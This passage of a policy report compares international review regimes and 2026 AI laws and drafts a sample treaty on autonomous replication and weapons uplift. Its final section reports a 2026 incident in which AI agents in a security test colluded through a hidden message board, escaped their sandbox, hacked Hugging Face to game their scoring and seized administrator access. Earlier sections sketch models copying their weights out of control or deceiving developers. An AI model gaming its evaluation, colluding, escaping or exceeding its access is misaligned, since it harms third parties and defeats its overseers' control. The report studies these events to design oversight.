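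This was close to the central failure behind the later disaster, but the experts only suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. They also judged NISA to be "effectively independent", although it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and suggested that the law could make this independence clearer. Japan postponed a follow-up visit it had planned for February 2010, saying that the review would be more useful after NISA had acted on its own advisers' proposals.

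Sixteen days after the 2007 mission ended, an earthquake struck near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. At one reactor, the ground acceleration was about two and a half times the maximum the design assumed. The running reactors shut down safely, which NISA could take as proof that the margins were generous, but the earthquake also showed that the designers had underestimated the worst case.

The Government of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, an inquiry into the Fukushima accident, describes a 2002 official assessment that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Seismologists disagreed, and the government's disaster council later left this kind of earthquake out of its planning because none was on record there. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, estimated a roughly one in 10,000 chance each year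 of a tsunami higher than the plant was designed for, and concluded that the risk was not high.

Foreign regulators could hardly have settled a dispute among Japanese seismologists, but they could have insisted on legal rules for severe accidents, which would have been useful whatever caused the loss of power. After the accident, the Government of Japan (2012) told the other parties that protection against severe accidents had been insufficient. Claims Journal (2016) recounts that investigations in Japan also blamed complacency and collusion between regulators and the industry. The visitors in 2007 had seen the arrangement that made this collusion easy and called it adequate.

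The Atomic Energy Society of Japan criticized the government for limiting the scope of the 2007 review and not applying for the follow-up. A second IAEA team visited in 2016 and asked for a stronger inspection system. A Japanese regulator told the Associated Press (2016) that the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and Japan had never dealt with it. This time parliament changed the law within about a year. Unlike in 2007, Japan had a more independent regulator and a public that had lived through a disaster.

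Japan probably wrote its 2010 report in good faith. The report was wrong because officials and companies shared an assumption, and nobody had the authority to overrule it. The same could happen with autonomous replication if a developer assumes that its models cannot copy themselves and never tests them properly. Reviewers would have to ask what evidence supports the claim and say plainly when it is inadequate.

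### An amendment that became a declaration

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed adding the main lesson of Fukushima to the convention. Its amendment required states to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that would contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The amendment's last sentence applied the same objectives to existing plants, which made it the expensive part of the proposal.

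Two thirds of the parties voting at the 2014 review meeting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and ended the same day without adopting the amendment. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the parties had agreed to proceed by consensus and concluded that they could not reach it. They unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

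| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratify it | None |
| New plants | Prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination off the site | Much the same objective |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives to find and make improvements | Assess regularly and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" |
| Reporting | No new duty | Describe progress in each national report, starting with the next review |

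Diplomats told Nasralla (2015), in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, that the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. A senior American official said that ratification would have distracted countries from taking full part in the reviews. Some diplomats also feared that a harsher treaty would put off states already reluctant to be reviewed. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the opposition was mostly political, since some governments could hardly have got an amendment through their parliaments. He thought many also feared the cost of refitting old plants.

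The United States and Russia also had commercial reasons to resist the proposal. Swissinfo noted that the United States generated more nuclear power than any other country and that Russia exported the most reactors. The two governments resisted the proposal together while their relations were at their worst since the Cold War.

Their argument about delay had some merit. An amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, perhaps years later, while the declaration applied to everybody's next report. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, warned that a split would have produced a "two tiered" system. But the declaration left each government to decide what was reasonably practicable for its old reactors, as Japan had decided for itself before 2011.

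Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that the parties chose the declaration over a vote on the amendment. Despite a serious accident, a detailed proposal and four years of public attention, the United States and Russia, which had the most to lose, prevented a binding rule. Like the long wait for biological inspections, this is a reason to include the most important obligations in an AI agreement from the start.

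### Money laundering: grades, visits and a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts much more pressure on governments, although it is not based on a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it took on terrorist financing after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Its 40 recommendations set out what national laws should contain, which companies governments should supervise and how authorities should share information. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. FATF has about 65 staff in Paris, according to CNAS (2022), an American think tank, so governments lend it most of the people who carry out its reviews.

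A review, which the FATF calls a mutual evaluation, produces two sets of grades. For the first, assessors read the text of the law and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each recommendation. For the second, they grade the country from low to high on 11 results that the laws should achieve, such as convictions for money laundering or the confiscation of criminal property. A country can therefore be rated compliant for its law on terrorist financing but get a low grade for results because it never uses that law.

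To give the second set of grades, the assessors spend about two weeks in the country. They interview police, prosecutors, supervisors and banks, and ask for case files and statistics. They don't search offices or open bank accounts, and the government knows when they are coming. The visits still put the FATF well beyond the minimal model, at about the level of an international audit. The member governments then discuss the draft and publish the report.

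Countries with very poor grades usually have about a year to improve. If they don't, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. It puts the worst cases on a shorter "black list", where Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea in October 2022. The FATF updates both lists three times a year. Before it removes a country from the grey list, a team visits again to check that the reforms have begun.

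The FATF cannot fine anyone. Many banks carry out extra checks on payments from grey-listed countries, although the FATF does not ask them to. A bank in London or New York that handles these payments risks very large fines from its own regulators if dirty money gets through, so it may demand more documents, charge more or close the accounts of banks in the listed country. Local businesses then find it harder to pay suppliers or borrow abroad, and they complain to their government.

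Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. It works only if investors trust the FATF's judgement and the listed country competes with others for their money. Morse found that listed countries were quicker than other countries to criminalize terrorist financing to the FATF's standard.

Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its gross domestic product. Drafting a criminal law and training some prosecutors costs a tiny fraction of that, so almost any government that needs foreign capital has a reason to comply.

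Researchers disagree about whether the banks are what makes governments act. In a working paper, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that cast doubt on the market explanation, as do some earlier findings. The doubt is reasonable, because governments may have other reasons to act. A finance minister may dislike seeing the country next to Iran on a list, or may use the list to get a delayed bill through parliament. The United States and the European Union may also press listed countries directly.

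The answer matters for AI because no companies yet put financial pressure on countries with poor AI laws, as banks do on countries with poor controls on money laundering. If embarrassment is enough, an international body could publish a list of countries with poor AI laws and expect some to improve. If financial pressure is essential, the list would work only if companies reacted to it. Chipmakers and owners of large data centres could demand more information from customers in listed countries, and insurers could charge those customers more. These companies would probably do this only if their own regulators punished them for carelessness, as financial regulators punish banks. The Beijing scientists' condition on market access would replace these private decisions with a government rule.

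Market pressure also harms people who have done nothing wrong. To avoid risk, banks can drop whole countries instead of checking each customer, and stricter rules have made it harder for exporters in some poorer countries to finance their trade. A similar list for AI might cut off universities and hospitals from computing power because their government was slow to pass a law.

### What each addition costs and buys

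The three regimes ask governments to give up increasing amounts of control.

| Regime | Who asks the questions | What a state gives up | What others gain | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | Independent experts, using shadow reports | Control over the public account of its conduct | A second source of facts | Modest improvement after repeated reviews |
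| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other governments | Some privacy about its safety rules | Technical criticism from experienced regulators | Weak: Japan did not act on important criticism |
| Financial Action Task Force | Officials from other governments, during a visit | Control over how others grade its laws, and possibly some foreign investment | A judgement on whether the laws work, and a cost for failure | Good for new laws, weaker for less crime |

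Questioning governments about their reports, as the torture convention's committee does, would probably give an AI agreement the most benefit for the effort. It requires no access to secret sites, and a committee of ten people can do it with a small staff. Shadow reports from outside groups would be more useful for detecting weapons uplift, which outsiders can test for in public models, than for detecting autonomous replication inside a company's own network, which only employees would see.

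A short visit modelled on the FATF's would intrude more on national sovereignty, but less than the word "inspection" suggests, because the visitors would examine the national authority and not the AI models. They could ask officials to show, for one real alarm, when the company reported it, who investigated and what the regulator decided. These details would be hard to fake if the authority had never handled a case.

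### Powerful states and laws for show

Critics of peer review say that governments go easy on powerful states, and the evidence supports them, though powerful states do receive some criticism. In 2006 the Committee Against Torture told the United States that its understanding of mental torture was too narrow, at a time when American agencies were using brutal interrogation methods on terrorism suspects. This frank criticism had little visible effect, and the methods became clearly illegal only in January 2009, by order of a new president.

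The FATF has also given large countries bad grades. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying companies' real owners. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from its central reporting duty. The United States stayed off the grey list because its other grades were good enough under the ordinary rules. Two other G20 members were put on the list, Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025.

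Russia is a clearer case of politics holding the FATF back. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Decisions on the lists need broad agreement among members, some of which have close ties to Russia.

Even a fair list would affect powerful states less. A listed country suffers because it needs foreign banks, and many of the most important banks are American. A public list for AI would have the same weakness as the Beijing scientists' trade penalty, and would put the most pressure on countries that host no frontier developer. It could still stop careless companies from moving to places with weaker laws, but it would not control the main source of the danger.

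Negotiators can reduce favouritism but not remove it. Independent experts have less reason than diplomats to be polite, and automatic rules are harder to bend than case-by-case decisions. A treaty could require a public hearing for any state that misses two reports or fails a particular test. The two superpowers might accept this if it applied to both, because each would want the other questioned.

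A government can also pass a law only to satisfy its reviewers. The FATF's figures suggest this is common. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many were still not using them effectively. Morse's study also concerns the adoption of laws, so it cannot show that terrorists found it harder to raise money.

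Pakistan's time on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, shows how hard it can be to tell real reform from reform done for show. In February 2020, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. India and the United States had demanded action against him for more than a decade. The verdict came a few days before a FATF meeting on Pakistan's progress. Critics suspected that the timing was deliberate, and they may well have been right, but Saeed did go to prison.

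A law passed for show can also become useful later. Chilean prosecutors can now charge a police officer with torture under a modern definition, whatever the legislators' motives. A ban on autonomous replication would similarly give a future prosecutor or whistleblower a law to cite. But it would not help much before the first copy escaped unless reviewers also checked that somebody was enforcing it.

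## AI laws and reporting systems already in place

A government can declare only what it knows about its AI companies, and it learns most of that through the legal duties it places on them. By December 2026, the European Union, California and China had binding rules for developers of advanced AI. New York had a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the White House had a voluntary accord with six companies. None of these texts bans autonomous replication, and only the Chinese rules come close to banning weapons uplift. The EU and the two American states require companies to manage such risks and report serious incidents to a regulator.

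### Rules for the largest developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring, but the list doesn't include replication or help with weapons. The Act deals with these dangers by putting extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act's preamble, which creates no duties, mentions models that copy themselves and models that make weapons easier to develop.

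The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, order companies to withdraw them and impose fines. *Global Rules After the Midterms* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and where the EU was affected. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month.

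A code of practice gives the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

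California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. This reporting could matter a great deal for replication, because an AI agent working on a company's servers could copy itself long before the company releases the model.

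New York nearly enacted a red line. The original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and made most of the text match California's law.

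China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid public AI services to produce content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The content rules presumably prohibit some help with making weapons, such as instructions for producing nerve gas. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not restrict a company or laboratory that uses a model internally. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cybersecurity incidents within one hour and most other companies to do so within four hours.

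President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding", on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to stop them from hacking other systems. They also promised outside audits and an independent board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which also mentions no duty to report incidents to the government.

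Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed under the accord to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | Autonomous replication | Weapons uplift | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
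| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | No ban, duty to manage the risk | No ban, duty to manage the risk | To the AI Office "without undue delay", or in 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No ban, duty to publish and follow a framework | The same | To the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days; to an appropriate authority in 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
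| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as California | The same as California | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, several measures | In force | No specific ban | Partly banned, as illegal content in public services | Major cybersecurity incidents, to the authorities in 1 to 4 hours | 10 million yuan in the gravest cybersecurity cases, or suspension of the service |
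| US accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No ban, promise of internal controls | No specific ban | None in Duball's account | None |

The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation.

### Limits that companies write for themselves

California lets companies choose their own limits and then makes them enforceable. A large developer has to state in its framework which capabilities would be dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and it breaks the law if it ignores the framework. Signatories to the EU's code similarly define risk levels in advance and promise not to go ahead with a model whose risk they consider unacceptable.

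California's law resembles the Paris Agreement's pledges, except that the state can fine a company for missing its own target. A company that promises never to release a model able to copy itself has a binding red line, but one that promises only to "monitor" the ability has almost none. A company can also change its promise without anyone's permission, though it has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

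Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders signed by policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on self-declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents support this concern, because the Commission would have had less need to ask if the companies had reported every relevant incident. However, it may also have been checking figures it already had.

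California makes lying riskier by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk and by protecting employees who report dangers. However, the maximum fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, the same as for other violations. An honest report could cost a company far more in lost customers and lawsuits, so the fine alone is a weak reason to file one.

The American accord is harder to assess because parts of the federal system are secret. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews frontier models. The review could tell the government a great deal about dangerous capabilities, but other countries would learn nothing from it unless Washington shared the results. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an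 Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways because it moves the industry toward a standard for self-regulation. That is a fair point about domestic policy, but a foreign government can hardly rely on a voluntary standard.

### One escaped copy and several definitions

Suppose an AI agent at a California company rents servers in Germany and copies its own model onto them. The copy runs for a week before anyone notices, and it causes no injuries or damage. This is autonomous replication by almost any definition, but most of the rules in the table would not clearly require anyone to report it.

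California's law counts the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A company would still have to report an escape that hurt no one if the model had deceived the company to get past its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escape might not qualify if the model simply found a badly protected password. New York's shorter reporting deadline would not help in that case, because its definitions largely follow California's.

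Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The German copy causes none of these. A company that has signed the code would still have to report it within five days, because the code covers models that copy out their own weights. But the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the agent escaped during a test of an unreleased model, the company's lawyers could argue that the EU was not entitled to a report.

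If a Chinese company's AI escaped in a similar way, the company would have to assess the escape against thresholds for cybersecurity incidents, which depend on factors such as leaked data, disrupted services and financial losses. An escape in which the AI copied itself but did no damage would probably fall below them.

The laws also differ in which models they cover. EU law treats a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk, but the same model is below California's threshold. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that lawmakers would have wanted to include.

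California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" in making weapons, but the harm has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives a beginner only the basic steps might not meet that definition.

These differences would make international declarations misleading. The United States could report no incidents for a year and the EU five, even if the same events had happened in both places. A treaty would need its own definition of a reportable copy, which each state would write into its law. The easiest definition to apply would cover any copy that no authorized person had approved, whether or not it caused harm.

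### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a Council of Europe treaty, already combines national AI laws with reports to an international body. The Council, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention requires each party to adopt laws or other measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also set up an independent national body with enough powers and money to oversee compliance.

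Article 24 of the Council of Europe treaty (2024) requires each party to report within two years of joining, and then "periodically", on what it has done to apply the convention. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which decides on their format and can make recommendations about how to apply the treaty. There are no inspectors, and states are supposed to settle disputes by negotiation. Depending on the rules the conference adopts, governments could question each other about the reports or simply file them.

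The convention does not contain a ban on autonomous replication or anything close to one. It only requires parties to assess whether certain *uses* of AI need a moratorium or prohibition because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could carry out this assessment conscientiously without banning anything.

It also has large exemptions:

- Matters of national defence are outside the treaty altogether.
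- Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these activities still have to respect international law.
- It does not cover research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- It fully covers companies only when they act for public authorities. For other private activity, each government has to address the risks but can choose how.

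Each party to the convention must declare publicly how it will deal with companies. The EU will apply the convention's principles to them through its AI Act. Norway will apply the principles directly, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can check these declarations against national law, although Ukraine's wording leaves very little to check.

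The exemptions came from a dispute between the EU and the United States, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the negotiations. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. American negotiators said they could accept binding rules only for public-sector uses of AI, and Canada, Japan and Britain backed them. The United States did want the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join and then exempt their own abuses, but EU governments had not given the European Commission a mandate to agree.

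Each of them therefore obtained an exemption for the area it found hardest to regulate. Hoxtell thinks this made the treaty attractive to more countries but will probably limit its effectiveness. European officials had accepted a weaker text so that more countries, especially the United States, would join. The United States signed in 2024, but Hoxtell considers ratification under Trump highly unlikely. So far, the EU has given up stricter rules on companies in return for an American signature, which does not oblige the United States to report.

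Ratification has been slow elsewhere too. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but by 23 October only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May. The other signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, while China and Russia have not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, and none of its members has signed separately, so the remaining ratifications will have to come from states such as Norway, Britain or Moldova.

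Even if four more signatories, including three member states, ratified the treaty on 10 December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027. The first reports would not be due until April 2029, about five years after negotiators finished the text.

The convention still has one clause worth copying in an AI agreement. It requires parties to exchange relevant information about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. The exemption for unreleased systems does not limit this duty. A government that learned of a dangerous escape from a company's laboratory might therefore have to tell the other parties if the escape threatened those interests. It could decide when to do so, because the duty applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline.

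### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has already produced international reports, but companies rather than governments write them, and no law requires them. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, launched a system for companies to report how they apply the code.

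The first version asked 39 open-ended questions in seven sections. Companies described how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents, govern themselves, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and try to benefit society. They could write as much or as little as they liked. It was open only to organizations in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follow the OECD's AI principles, which left out Chinese developers.

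*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the 24 reports that organizations had filed by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Three quarters of the organizations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Fayston Preparatory School among the early participants, but not Meta or xAI.

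The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were difficult to compare. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of other companies' systems. Several marked questions as not applicable. About a third of the reports referred back to earlier answers instead of answering each question separately.

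Some of this is reasonable, since a school and a frontier developer face different risks. But readers can't tell from these reports which company is most likely to lose control of a model. The questions are mostly about policies and procedures, so a company could answer them fully and honestly without mentioning any accidents.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* analyzes the first 20 submissions. Companies said that writing the report clarified who was responsible for what and got technical, legal and executive staff to talk to each other. Governments reported similar benefits from their biological weapons declarations. Developers of highly capable models also said they had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, and according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD says that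 listing a report does not mean endorsing or certifying it.

Participants strongly opposed ranking the Hiroshima reports because they thought a ranking could punish honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness would probably score worse than one that writes only in generalities. Without some outside check, a ranking would mostly compare the companies' writing. The money laundering reviews avoid this problem by having assessors look beyond what a country says about itself.

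The second version, launched in May 2026, addresses some of the complaints. It has separate questions for developers, companies that build applications and companies that use AI, and it covers AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations had promised to file, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The form is more structured, which should help readers compare answers, but the answers are no easier to verify. Bogen and colleagues listed stronger verification among the improvements the system needs.

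### Reports that stop at the national regulator

Together, the existing systems contain most parts of the minimal model, but none requires regulators to share incident reports with foreign governments. Under the binding laws, incident reports go to a regulator in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany or Beijing. The Hiroshima reports cross borders, but they contain policies instead of incidents.

The EU is a partial exception because one AI Office receives reports about frontier models for all 27 member states. Its members have in effect accepted an international reporting body with the power to impose fines. They could do this because they already had a common market, common courts and decades of practice in sharing authority, which the United States and China do not have with each other.

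Governments would need only modest legal changes to share more information. The AI Act already allows EU authorities to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if both have agreed to protect it. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. California has no duty to inform the federal government, which could tell other countries but has no general duty to do so. American states cannot join treaties, so an international agreement would depend on states passing reports through the federal government unless Congress passed a national law.

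| Government | What it could declare now | What it might not know |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Models that companies have notified, serious incidents, fines and orders | Escapes during tests before release |
| United States | Companies' commitments under the accord, results of voluntary reviews, anything the states pass on | Incidents that caused no injury, or that no state law covers |
| China | Registered public AI services, major cybersecurity incidents | Escapes that stayed below the cybersecurity thresholds |

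The first public figures on American incidents should come from California, which has to publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. The summary will combine all the companies' reports, so other governments could learn from it whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer is careless. That would still be more than most governments could learn from any source available in 2026.

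### Military and intelligence systems

The laws are weakest where governments use AI themselves. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so the Pentagon could in principle write terms that prevent a company from telling the state about an incident.

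These exemptions now affect the same companies that the civilian laws target. In May 2026, the US Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A model can therefore be subject to a reporting duty when a bank uses it but not when an intelligence agency does, even though its ability to copy itself is the same.

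Governments will not describe their classified systems to each other, so declarations about weapons uplift probably cannot cover their own programmes. Replication is easier to cover, because an agreement could ask each government to state once a year how many unauthorized copies its military and intelligence agencies had found, without naming the system or the mission. Nobody could check the number. But if an agency's software escaped onto foreign servers, the government would at least have an agreed way to say that it was an accident, and a domestic rule requiring the agency to report it.

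## A sample agreement on two red lines, tested on a 2026 incident

A complete agreement on the minimal model could fit on one page. The one below is an illustration that no government has proposed. It combines the most useful parts of the older treaties and the AI laws of 2026, but leaves out inspection. A good test case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI attacked the company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI and outside investigators have both published detailed accounts.

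### The sample text

1. No AI system may copy itself or another AI system onto any computer, or start such a copy, unless a named person has approved the number of copies and their location.
2. Nobody may give the public access to an AI system that provides weapons uplift. A system provides uplift if, in a test the parties have agreed on, people who use it complete substantially more of the steps towards a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon than similar people who have only a search engine. Researchers with a licence from the national authority may use such systems for protective work.
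3. Within 18 months, each state makes both acts illegal for individuals, companies and its own agencies. Its national authority can demand information, halt a test and shut down a system. The law protects employees who report breaches, and it punishes concealment more heavily than the breach itself.
4. By 31 March each year, each state reports its laws, the number of frontier models on its territory (including those that companies use only internally), the tests for both red lines and who ran them, the number of incidents, and the investigations, halts and penalties that followed. It also gives the number of unauthorized copies its military and intelligence agencies found.
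5. A developer informs the national authority within 24 hours after anyone working for it learns that an AI system has provided weapons uplift to the public or, without approval, has copied itself, reached computers outside the developer's control, or taken administrator-level control of the systems that contain it. Within another 48 hours, the authority informs the international body and every affected state. A full account follows within 30 days.
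6. The international body publishes annual reports and full incident accounts when they arrive. A state may black out passages but has to say how much it removed and why.
7. Any state may ask another a written question about its reports. The answer is due within 30 days, and the body publishes both.

### Reasons for the wording

The rule on replication doesn't mention harm, because it is meant to catch copies before they do damage. Approval must specify the number of copies and their location. Otherwise, an engineer's general instruction to "use more computers if you need them" could count as approval for almost any copying. The rule also covers copies of other AI systems, so that an agent can't legally install a slightly different model instead of copying itself.

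The rule doesn't ban systems that are merely capable of copying themselves. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also lets a company build a very risky system without breaking any rule until something goes wrong.

For weapons, the agreed test replaces the vague word "materially". Suppose beginners with a search engine complete 20 of 100 steps in a harmless stand-in task, and beginners with the AI system complete 35. The parties would have to decide in advance whether 15 extra steps are too many. Companies would then know the limit, although a test on beginners would miss a system that helps only experts.

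The annual report requires mostly numbers because a whistleblower or a victim can contradict a number more easily than a description of company policy. The full account of an incident starts with the four items on California's form, which Counsel Stack reproduces: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The sample agreement would add the countries affected, the cause, and whether the AI system could have altered its own logs. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outside researchers to investigate the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

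The United States could not currently carry out the third article because it has no comprehensive federal law on AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection as part of a wider set of rules on AI that automates AI research.

The right to ask questions puts the sample agreement slightly above the minimal model on the ladder of enforcement. It adds little burden, and without this right, a state that noticed a contradiction in another's report would have no agreed way to raise it.

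### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service.

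About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring system. METR found less evidence that they were trying to get the answers themselves.

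The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess how well the company had responded. They said they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in when making some editorial decisions. Even so, they obtained about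 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than the sample agreement would give any foreign government.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. The right-hand column shows what the sample agreement would have required.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Duty under the sample |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Inform the authority by 27 May and other states by 29 May |
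| 27 June | After an alert, staff traced unusual network activity to a security test and advised that the test need not stop | Unclear |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and took it offline | Inform the authority by 6 July and other states by 8 July |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its security tests | None |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | None, because the developer did not know |
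| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in | None for Hugging Face, which was the victim |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face | Inform the authority by 21 July and other states by 23 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | None |

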